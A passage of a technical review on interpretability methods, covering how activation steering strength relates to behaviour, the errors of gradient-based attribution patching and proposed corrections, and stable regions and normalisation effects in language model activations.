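They tested these predictions on eleven real models with up to 8 billion parameters. The average loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around steering strength 0 in every model. To measure the probability of a concept, they sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at each strength and asked another model, Gemma 3 12B, whether the concept was present. Most of these curves were S-shaped. They were more erratic when steering at early layers, and less regular for "lying" than for "joy".

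One of the exceptions came largely from how the judge scored the outputs. Steering a small Gemma model towards "evil" made the measured probability rise early, dip and then rise again, but the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge a stricter prompt, with examples of what not to count, removed most of the early rise.

### A logistic readout of the concept

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reach a similar result from the linear representation hypothesis. They assume that an activation h is a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, and that a logistic classifier can read each concept from it. The log-odds of a concept are then w·h + b, where the weights w point along the concept's direction d. They also assume that the model's probability of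 giving the answer that fits the concept equals the classifier's probability. Steering replaces h with h + αd, and the log-odds become

w·h + b + α(w·d)

The last term does not depend on h, so steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every input. The linear relationship comes entirely from the logistic readout and would hold even if the concept directions overlapped. Assuming they are nearly perpendicular only justifies treating w as parallel to d.

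Bigelow and colleagues treat examples in the prompt as a second way to shift the log-odds. Their full model is

log-odds = b + kα + γN^κ

where N is the number of examples in the prompt that show the behaviour, κ is less than 1 and b now stands for the log-odds with no steering and no examples. Suppose that b = −6, k = 2, γ = 1 and κ = 0.5. Without steering, the behaviour becomes more likely than not after 36 examples. At a strength of 1, it takes 16 examples, and at a strength of 2 only four. Equal steps in log-odds can therefore have quite unequal effects on behaviour.

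They tested this model on yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. They steered Llama-3.1-8B with CAA and put up to 128 examples in the prompt. After fitting the model's four constants, they predicted behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average, and the results were similar on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Probability was roughly proportional to strength between −1 and 1. Over a wider range, the relationship was S-shaped, from −3 to 3 for three personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. At much larger strengths, the answers drifted towards chance and the fitted model no longer applied.

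Both derivations assume that nothing non-linear lies between the push and the logits, so the log-odds necessarily change linearly with the push. A real transformer has attention, MLPs and normalisation there, so the success of these predictions matters more than the derivations. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that normalisation alone keeps the logits bounded, which means the log-odds cannot keep growing linearly. The derivations are most useful for showing how much curvature comes from the choice of measure alone.

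Both derivations also imply that a vector has the same effect on the log-odds of every input, but Tan and colleagues found that the slope varies widely between inputs and is often negative. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their model to averages over 100 random prompts for each combination of settings, so a high correlation does not show that individual inputs respond equally. The token-based model also has a problem with multiple-choice questions, because it implies that if steering raises "A" against "B" on one question, it does so on all of them, including those where B is the wanted answer.

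### Straight lines in questionnaire scores

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that a response can stay close to proportional under fairly large pushes. They studied five moral concerns from a theory in psychology (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each concern, they built a mean-difference vector from short moral scenarios and added it to the last token's activation at one layer, using seven pushes from −20% to 20% of the average activation length at that layer. At each push, they used the probabilities of the five possible answers to calculate the model's average rating, from 1 to 5, on questionnaire items about the same concern.

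They then fitted a straight line to the seven scores. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the line had a positive slope and an R² of at least 0.90, so it accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the scores. In their example model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all five concerns met this standard, and care, fairness and sanctity had an R² above 0.97. A straight line also fitted well when they replaced the mean difference with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many simpler features. In the 11 models they checked, mean-difference pushes within this range lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by at most 2.25 percentage points.

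A response can be clearly curved even when a linear fit has an R² of 0.90. If the response has a linear and a quadratic term, and the fitted line has an intercept, the quadratic term can be half as large as the linear one at a 20% push. The effect would then be three times as large in one direction as in the other. A quadratic term of this size corresponds to a tolerance of about 0.5 in the linear-range formula. An R² of 0.97 limits the quadratic term to about 27% of the linear one.

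For each combination, Yu and colleagues used the layer with the steepest slope among those that met the R² standard, which also favoured linear results. The result of 68 out of 70 therefore shows that almost every combination had at least one layer with a good linear fit, but not that most layers had one. The changes in behaviour were also small. With the reported slope of 1.42 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 20% push moves the rating by less than 0.3 points. Ratings must level off as they approach 1 or 5, but such a small change may stay on the nearly straight part of the curve.

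These results are compatible with *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, which found that most inputs left the linear range at a common steering strength. That study measured the loss on one input at a time, while a questionnaire score averages over many items, so upward and downward deviations from linearity can cancel out. The two studies also used different steering directions and strengths, which may contribute to the difference.

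For other behaviours, the effect is not proportional to steering strength. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) fitted curves of effect against strength and rejected a proportional response. It distinguishes a vector's potency (how little strength it needs) from its efficacy (how large its effect can become). If responses were proportional, one slope per vector would be enough to compare two vectors, but when they are curved, the comparison can depend on the strength. For example, if one vector's effect at strength α is 2α/(α + 0.5) and another's is 10α/(α + 9), the first has the larger effect at α = 1 (1.3 versus 1.0), but the second has the larger effect at α = 9 (5.0 versus 1.9).

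## Why do gradients misjudge which components matter?

An attribution patching score is inaccurate when the gradient changes between the original activation and the patched one. The score may be close to zero for a component that matters, or large for one that does not.

### Saturation

Suppose an output is the sigmoid of a single activation a, 1/(1 + e^(−a)), and a patch changes a from 3 to 0. The output falls from 0.95 to 0.50, so the true effect is −0.45. But the curve is nearly flat at 3, with a slope of only 0.045, so the gradient estimate is −0.14. The second derivative there is −0.041, which makes the second-order term ½ × (−0.041) × 3² = −0.18. Adding it gives −0.32, which is closer but still too small because the second derivative also changes between 3 and 0.

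A function is saturated where it flattens out like this. Attribution patching underestimates the effect of a patch that starts on the flat part and overestimates the effect of one that ends there. For the reverse patch, from 0 to 3, the slope of 0.25 predicts a rise of 0.75, but the true rise is 0.45. Adding the second-order term does not help, because a sigmoid has no curvature at 0. A component's score can therefore depend heavily on which of the two prompts supplies the gradient.

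Attention weights saturate in the same way. An attention head computes a score for each token from two vectors, a query and a key. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, which set how much information the head copies from each token. If only one token's key changes, that token's weight is a sigmoid of its score. A head with 95% of its attention on one token can therefore lose about half of that attention when the token's key is patched, even though the gradient for the key is small.

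Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in *AtP* and proposed recomputing the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, using the gradient only for what happens after that. In the example, this replaces −0.14 with the exact −0.45. Correcting the scores of all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

### Cancellation

A component can affect the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. If a patch has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, its total effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99 for that part and 0.01 for the total, which makes the component look ten times less important than it is.

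Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a ten-layer model where the whole indirect effect above runs through a single later layer, dropping that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping each of the other eight gives 0.01. The sum is 1.08, so the final score is 0.12, close to the true 0.10.

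But a component whose direct and indirect effects cancelled exactly would score 0.11, even though patching it would change nothing. GradDrop is therefore more useful for avoiding missed components than for measuring their effects. The evidence that cancellation causes gradients to miss components is also limited. In Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of three important neurons. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as cancellation would imply. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

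### The first measurements of the error

Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching with activation patching in a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions. For the connections between components, the estimated effects were only weakly related to the measured effects, with an R² of 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, so they concluded that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

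The slope is poor evidence that attribution patching generally doubles effects. The slopes of the two possible regression lines multiply to R², so swapping the axes would give a slope of about 0.51, which by the same reasoning would suggest that attribution patching halves them. The outliers are stronger evidence of overestimation. For these connections, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its original value to its patched value and found that the effect levelled off, so the gradient at the original value did overestimate it.

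Despite these errors, attribution patching was good at finding circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task. A ranking of connections can be useful even if the estimated effect sizes are wrong. Across three tasks, attribution patching's ranking matched circuits identified by hand better overall than an established method based on real patching did, although these circuits are an imperfect standard.

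Syed and colleagues also note that attribution patching gives no information when it uses KL divergence, a common measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. KL divergence is zero when the patched model's output matches the original's and positive otherwise, so the unpatched model is at a minimum. Every slope there is zero, so the method predicts that no patch has any effect. They instead used task-specific measures such as the logit difference.

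Kramár and colleagues tested methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and judged each by how many model runs it needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including one that patches random groups of components, and their corrected version, AtP*, did better still. Most of the improvement for attention components came from recomputing the attention weights. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation varies from prompt to prompt.

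They used the scores only to decide which components to patch first and did not report how well the estimated sizes matched the measured ones. To check for components that still score too low, they patch random subsets of the low-scoring components and calculate a statistical upper limit on the size of any effect the ranking missed.

### Component-level and downstream curvature

Zhang and Wang described the error more generally, as the second-order term plus the remainder in the Taylor expansion. If the curvature changes by at most L per unit of distance along the patch, the remainder is no larger than L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the patch. When they estimated L from three points along each patch, this limit held for 82% of the cases they checked in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Three points can miss where the curvature changes fastest, which may explain the exceptions.

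Their reliability score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the attribution patching estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / 2|g·δ|

For the sigmoid patch from 3 to 0, R is 0.18/0.14, or about 1.4 when computed from the unrounded values. A score this high is a clear warning, but it still understates the error, which is 2.3 times the estimate. Computing R requires no patching, so a researcher can use it to choose which estimates to check.

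On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the heads and neurons. These included 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. The score distinguished bad estimates from good ones much better once Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest changes or the smallest effects. It is therefore most reliable for the components researchers care about most.

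Three results support their conclusion that the error comes mainly from the network downstream of the patch. The error did not correlate with component-level curvature. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole response was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's curvature alone produced errors of more than 750%, much worse than no correction.

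This comparison is less decisive than it looks. In the formula m″·f′² + m′·f″, a neuron's own curvature f″ is multiplied by m′, the slope of everything downstream. Because m′ differs from neuron to neuron, f″ could correlate poorly with the total even if m′·f″ were the larger term. A correction that leaves out m′ also has the wrong scale.

Other results from the same study suggest that a neuron's own nonlinearity, f, is a large source of error. Changing a neuron's input from z to z′ has the same effect as changing its output from f(z) to f(z′). But on Pythia-2.8B, attribution patching had a median error of 35.4% for neuron inputs and only 6.2% for neuron outputs. If the neurons and prompts were the same, as the identical sample sizes suggest, most of the error for inputs came from f. Kramár and colleagues had patched neuron outputs for this reason.

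The conclusion is secure for patches to the residual stream or to an attention head's output, which, like steering, have no component-level curvature.

### The Hessian-vector correction

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding the second-order term. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, the matrix H has almost 17 million entries, but they never have to compute it in full. They compute the gradient g, then differentiate the number g·δ to get the vector Hδ. The correction is half the dot product of Hδ and δ. In their timings, the procedure took just under three times as long as attribution patching.

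A single second-order correction can overshoot when the change is large. If a patch moves the input of the sigmoid from 1 to 9, the true effect is 0.27 and the gradient estimate is 1.57. The second-order term is −2.91, so the corrected estimate is −1.33, which has the wrong sign and a larger error than the gradient estimate. The multi-step version divides the patch into equal steps, computes a new slope and curvature at the start of each step, and adds up the results. With five steps, the estimate is 0.24. The theoretical bound on the remaining error is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps.

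The table shows results for attention heads on three tasks. The names task is the one about John and Mary. In the greater-than task, the model predicts a plausible end year for a war, and in the factual task, it predicts the next word of a factual statement. The error is the average over the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. The last column is for integrated gradients, which multiplies the change by the average gradient over several points along the patch.

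| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | Not run |
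| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 32.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | Not run |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

On the names task, five steps removed most of the error in three of the four models. In the fourth, Pythia-410M, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, and five steps reduced it only to 18%. Zhang and Wang attribute the overshoot to changes too large for a single second-order expansion to approximate accurately.

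On the factual task, large errors remained after every correction, and were still between 32% and 64% with five steps. But in a separate test on the Gemma-2-2B factual task, one correction cut the median error across heads from 17.0% to 3.5%. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated in the heads with the largest effects, which researchers most want to identify.

These remaining errors are hard to explain by smooth curvature alone. As points are added, integrated gradients converges to the exact effect of a patch for any smooth response. For the sigmoid patch from 3 to 0, averaging the slopes at 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 and multiplying by the change of −3 gives −0.454, close to the true effect of −0.453. Yet on the factual task, integrated gradients left almost the same errors as the five-step correction. On the Pythia-410M names task, its error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35.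 The persistent error could come from a change too abrupt for 35 points to capture, or from a difference between the measured patch and the path the gradients follow. The published results do not show which explanation is correct.

Even an imperfect correction can change which components a researcher finds. On the names task, a GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated words had a measured effect of 0.77, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimated this effect at 0.17 and ranked the head 27th, low enough to be left out of most circuits. The head's reliability score of 1.32 indicated that the estimate was doubtful. One correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th.

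A researcher can save time by correcting only the flagged components. For GPT-2 on the names task, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. A threshold of 0.3 was too high on three other models. It flagged 7% to 19% of components, and correcting them reduced the median error by only 10% to 30%.

### Integrated gradients for one component or all

The version of integrated gradients in the table changes one head at a time, so it estimates the same effect that activation patching measures. With the same number of backward passes, the five-step correction was significantly more accurate than integrated gradients on two of nine tasks, with no clear difference on the other seven. The main obstacle for integrated gradients is computing time. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten points per head require 10,240 backward passes for each prompt. Zhang and Wang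 estimate that this would take about 25 days per task on one GPU, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 hours for a single Hessian-vector correction on models of that size.

Another version changes all components together, which takes much less compute because it needs only one pass per point, however many components there are. But each component's score then includes its interactions with all the others that are changing, so it may not match the effect of patching that component alone.

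The Hessian-vector correction involves a similar compromise to save compute. Zhang and Wang say it needs little compute because a single calculation covers all the heads, and they read off each head's share from the result. For head i, that share is δᵢ·Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ, which includes an interaction term for every other head j. Patching head i alone involves only the j = i term, but isolating that term for every head would take a separate calculation per head.

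### GIM and joint effects

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) begins with a case in which the gradient correctly predicts the effect of a single patch, but that effect is a misleading measure of the component's importance. Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing the score of either of the first two tokens moves all the weight to the other, which has the same value, so the output does not change. Removing both scores moves the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0.

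Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and prove that the gradient for each score is close to zero in such cases. Activation patching also gives zero here, so approximating it more closely would not help. They designed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to estimate the effect of changing several components together. During the backward pass, GIM flattens the softmax, which gives more weight to tokens with different values and keeps the gradient from vanishing. It also treats the scaling factor in each normalisation step as fixed.

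A third change halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If a query is 4x and a key is 5x, their product is 20x². Changing x from 3 to 0 lowers the product by 180, but the gradient predicts a fall of 360, so halving it gives the right answer. Halving is exact only when x changes to zero. If x changes from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100. The gradient predicts a fall of 120, and halving it gives 60, which is a larger error.

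GIM's results depend on the test. Edin and colleagues report the best performance to date on the circuit-finding part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard set of tests. But when Zhang and Wang compared GIM's scores with the effects of patching single heads, GIM was significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On the GPT-2 names task, for example, the error for the top five heads was 55% with GIM and 18% with attribution patching. GIM scores are therefore a poor substitute for activation patching when a researcher wants to know what each head does alone, although this comparison is not a fair test of GIM, which was designed to measure joint effects.

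A different comparison on Pythia-410M covered all heads, not only the five most important. GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%, AtP* to 2.9%, and the Hessian-vector correction to 1.0%. The AtP* result is weak evidence of how well the original method works, because Zhang and Wang wrote their own version, described GradDrop differently from Kramár and colleagues, and tested head outputs, whereas the attention repair is meant for queries and keys.

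### RelP and replacement slopes

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique divides an output, layer by layer, among the components that produced it. RelP is designed to match activation patching more closely without extra runs of the model.

For a neuron with the GELU activation function, RelP replaces the function's slope with the neuron's output divided by its input. This ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the current point, so it often describes a large change better than the slope at that point. Like GIM, RelP treats the scaling factor in normalisation as fixed and halves the gradients that pass back through products. Unlike GIM, it also treats the attention weights as fixed, which avoids the problems with the softmax but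 ignores any effect that comes from changing where a head attends.

On the names task, RelP matched activation patching better than attribution patching did in models from several families. The largest gain was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, perhaps because of the fixed weights. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so estimates that were all three times too large could still correlate perfectly. The result is therefore good evidence that RelP ranks MLP outputs well, but not that its estimates are the right size. Researchers must also choose rules for each type of layer to suit the model's architecture.

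### Correction from a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces Guided-AP, a statistical correction that works because many components in one layer have errors in the same direction. It patches a small, varied sample of components and adds their median error to the estimates for the rest. If the true effects in a sample exceed the estimates by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50, Guided-AP adds 0.02 to the other estimates. Using the mean would add 0.12, because of one unusual component.

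They tested the method on the 14,336 neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B. The method used 64 measurements for the sample and 192 to replace the largest estimates with exact values. The next table gives the total error as a percentage of the total measured effect, and the time per layer.

| Method | Names: error | Names: seconds | Factual: error | Factual: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
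| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| Exact values for the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
| Hessian-vector correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Four-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 131.5 | 1.76% | 131.6 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| Patching every neuron | 0% | 125.2 | 0% | 53.4 |

The four-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly, so whether a Hessian-vector correction saves time depends on the components and on how efficiently the software runs ordinary patches. Most of the error in this test was in the thousands of uncorrected neurons, so even perfect values for the 256 would have removed little of it. Guided-AP did better because it adjusted every estimate, but its advantage is in the many small effects. It found the ten most important neurons no more reliably than exact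 checks of the largest estimates, which already found nearly all of them.

Guided-AP can also learn each component's typical error from earlier prompts and use it to correct average effects over a whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues tested this on attention heads in two Qwen models. On the factual task, it reduced the error of these averages by 75% to 79%, without any measurements on the new prompts. On the names task with Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. They had measured mainly the heads with large estimates on each prompt, and a head's errors on those prompts may differ from its errors elsewhere. Learning the errors also takes many measurements. Where the correction helped, they calculate that it would save as many measurements as it had required after about 500 to 2,700 prompts.

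### From single effects to circuits

A circuit can be incomplete even when the effect of patching each component alone is estimated accurately. Suppose that two attention heads both supply the right answer and the model needs only one. Patching either head alone has no effect, so even exact activation patching gives both a score of zero, and a circuit built from the highest-scoring components would omit them.

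Researchers therefore test circuits as a whole. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measure faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when every component outside the circuit is set to its average value. They found that, for subject-verb agreement, circuits from RelP were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. To test completeness, they apply the same measure to everything outside the circuit. A high value means that the circuit leaves out something important. In the example, a circuit with only one of the two heads could be perfectly faithful but still incomplete, because the components outside it could also do the task.

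More accurate scores tend to give better circuits. Zhang and Wang used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare circuits from their multi-step correction with those from attribution patching and the less compute-intensive version of integrated gradients. In five of six combinations of model and task, their circuits recovered more of the model's performance and matched its behaviour more closely. The exception was the names task on Gemma-2-2B, where integrated gradients scored 3.29 for recovered performance and the multi-step correction scored 2.15. A score above 1 means that the circuit outperforms the whole model, which can happen when the circuit omits connections that work against the right answer. Those connections are part of how the model behaves, so a very high score can mean that the circuit is incomplete.

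Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their correction does not address completeness, and Zhang and colleagues say the same of Guided-AP. Assessing completeness requires measuring interactions between components, such as the term δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ for each pair. A model with 1,000 heads has about 500,000 pairs, and some redundancy involves three or more heads, so more precise estimates of single effects cannot replace patching groups of components together.

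## What happens under larger pushes?

As a push grows beyond the linear range, the output often hardly changes at first, then changes abruptly, and finally the text becomes incoherent. The first two stages depend on something that models learn in training. Normalisation accounts for part of the incoherence.

### Stable regions

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studied the flat stretch by moving gradually from one prompt's activation to another's. The prompts in one pair, both about a house, differed only in their last word, which was "very" in one and "in" in the other. The researchers ran the first prompt, but replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with a mixture of the two prompts' activations. They did this with 50 mixtures and measured how far each one moved the activation after the last layer.

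The output barely changed near either end of the mixing range and jumped in between, whereas a proportional response would have produced half of the total change at a half-and-half mixture. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. For prompts with similar meanings, such as two that ended in "mist" and "dust", the output changed almost linearly, which they interpret as movement inside a single region.

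The test was repeated with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training. In untrained models with random weights, the response was nearly linear. These models already have normalisation and nonlinear neurons, so the architecture alone does not produce the flat regions.

The logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions jumped in the same way, so the jump does not come from converting logits to probabilities. Bigelow and colleagues may have found nearly linear log-odds because they averaged over 100 prompts. If each prompt jumps at a different strength, the average rises gradually.

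Janiak and colleagues tested only a few fairly small models, and Gemma was an exception. They also made most of their changes after the first layer, whereas steering usually acts near the middle of a model. When they made the change after the seventh layer of a Qwen2 model, the jump was smoother but still clear.

### Are the flat regions a form of error correction?

*Activation plateaus*, a 2025 forum post, calls the flat stretch a plateau. One theory is that plateaus come from error correction. Researchers commonly assume that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so that concept directions overlap and each active concept adds a little noise to the others. To compute with overlapping concepts, a model would need to suppress this noise while still responding to real concepts. It should therefore be more sensitive to a push along one concept direction than to an equally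 large push along a mixture of two.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They rotated activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction, without changing their length, and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. The plateau ended at the angle where this change reached a threshold. They found this angle for two directions separately and for mixtures of them, then fitted an exponent p in

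(x/x₁)ᵖ + (y/x₂)ᵖ = 1

Here x and y are the components of a mixed push along the two directions when the plateau ends, and x₁ and x₂ are the pushes needed to end it along each direction alone. With each direction's sensitivity accounted for, a mixture needs no more push than a single direction if p is 2, but more if p is larger.

On Gemma-2-9B, the exponent for mean-difference directions, such as those for gender or a language, had a mean of 2.42 and a median of 2.30. The mean was 2.03 for random directions and 2.05 for a stricter control, the average difference between randomly paired activations. The exponent for mean-difference directions stayed above 2 in five other models, and it fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the concepts.

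The effect is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a single direction does, which is 5% larger when p is 2.3. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true value of p is probably higher, because a mean difference only approximates the direction that the model uses. In a small artificial network with known concept directions, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, and between 2.3 and 2.6 for test directions that had a cosine of about 0.8 with them.

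They acknowledge that plateaus could have another cause. A model might have learned to resist disturbances in general, or its layers might return activations to the curved surface where natural ones lie. The exponent is good evidence that models treat concept directions differently from arbitrary ones, but it doesn't show why plateaus exist.

### Basins and language steering

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) mapped the flat regions in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They moved an activation around a circle, keeping its length constant, and measured how fast a later layer's output changed with the angle. Where the output changes slowly, the layers bring nearby activations closer together. Finlayson and colleagues call such a region an attracting basin.

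They found that a barrier, where the output changes quickly, usually separates two natural activations, while pairs of synthetic activations with similar statistics tended to share one basin. The height of the barrier distinguished natural pairs from synthetic ones with scores of 0.94 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also reported that synthetic activations lack the plateaus of real ones. Matching the overall statistics of natural activations is therefore not enough to reproduce how a model responds to them.

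If steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another, a push can fail because it is too small or too large. Finlayson and colleagues tested this idea by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. Their steering vector was the mean difference between layer 16 activations on Chinese and English Wikipedia text. Along this direction, they saw one basin where the model's next token was English and another where it was Chinese.

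The experiment compared a fixed steering strength with an adaptive one, chosen to move each activation to the point in the neighbouring basin where the output changes most slowly. The table gives the percentages of most likely next tokens that were Chinese and that were clearly not Chinese, on 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

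| Strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Web: Chinese | Web: not Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, not tuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Adaptive steering beat the tuned fixed strength on both sets of text by statistically significant margins. But on Wikipedia it closed only 9% of the gap in non-Chinese tokens between the tuned fixed strength and the best possible choice, compared with 37% on the web pages. The centre of the basin is therefore a useful target, but often not the best one.

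Part of the adaptive method's gain may also come simply from skipping tokens whose activations already seem to be in the Chinese basin, while a fixed strength pushes those activations further. Comparing the adaptive method with a fixed strength that also skips these tokens would show how much the choice of landing point contributes.

### Normalisation turns a push into a rotation

Each layer normalises the residual-stream vector before reading it, which removes the vector's length and keeps its direction. A push therefore affects what the next layer reads only by rotating the vector. Suppose that the push is perpendicular to the activation, and let g be the length of the push divided by the length of the activation. The two vectors form the short sides of a right triangle, so the cosine of the angle between the steered activation and the push is

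g / √(1 + g²)

After normalisation, the part of the vector that comes from the original activation shrinks by a factor of 1/√(1 + g²).

| g | Cosine with the push | Rotation | What remains of the original activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 17° | 96% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 45° | 71% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 72° | 32% |

For small pushes, the cosine is nearly proportional to g. At g = 0.3 it is only 4% below the straight line, so normalisation doesn't explain the plateaus or the sudden jumps. Normalisation has a much larger effect on large pushes. Increasing g from 1 to 3 raises the cosine by only a third but more than halves what remains of the original activation, which carries the information about the prompt.

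With an extremely large push, the activation points in almost the same direction for every prompt. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* summarises a proof of this kind by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, who show that in a simplified model, normalisation drives the logits towards a limit that does not depend on the prompt. A model in that state cannot give a relevant answer, however well the steering vector represents the concept.

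Most directions are nearly perpendicular to a given activation, because the space has thousands of dimensions. When a direction is not nearly perpendicular, the same push can rotate different activations by different amounts. If the cosine before steering is c, the cosine afterwards is (c + g)/√(1 + 2cg + g²), where g is the length of the push divided by the length of the activation. A push with g = 1 raises a cosine of 0 to 0.71 and a cosine of −0.5 to 0.5.

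### Trigger and collapse

*Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) defines two thresholds for this cosine: the trigger, where the behaviour switches, and the collapse threshold, where the output turns into repetition or nonsense. Steering can control a behaviour only if it reaches the trigger before the collapse threshold.

Liu steers with the vector that a single MLP neuron adds to the residual stream. With one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, the model kept adding on simple addition problems until the cosine reached about 0.3, then switched sharply to multiplying. Its output began to collapse at a cosine of about 0.75, and Liu puts the collapse threshold near 0.84. In terms of length, the switch came at g = 0.31 and the collapse threshold at g = 1.5. A neuron in Qwen3-4B switched answers from English to Chinese on all 12 prompts tested, also at a cosine near 0.3.

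These triggers suggest one reason weak steering may have no visible effect. The push in the study of medical errors had g = 0.17, about half the trigger for Liu's two neurons. But triggers vary between behaviours, so this comparison does not show that a stronger push would have corrected the errors.

A sharp trigger also causes problems for gradient-based attribution. The gradient ranked the multiplication neuron last in a group of 61, even though that neuron had the largest curvature. But Liu's search of 200 neurons for high curvature found neurons that had no effect on the behaviour.

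Liu admits that the rule about the two thresholds is close to a definition, since control means the behaviour changes while the text stays coherent. The rule is informative only if researchers can predict the thresholds. Liu tested the collapse threshold with random neurons in eight models, using 24 per model in the main test. In seven models, the output collapsed on average when the push was 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the activation. In Gemma-3-4B, it collapsed at only 0.31 times, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.30. This would leave almost no room between collapse and a trigger like those of the arithmetic and language neurons.

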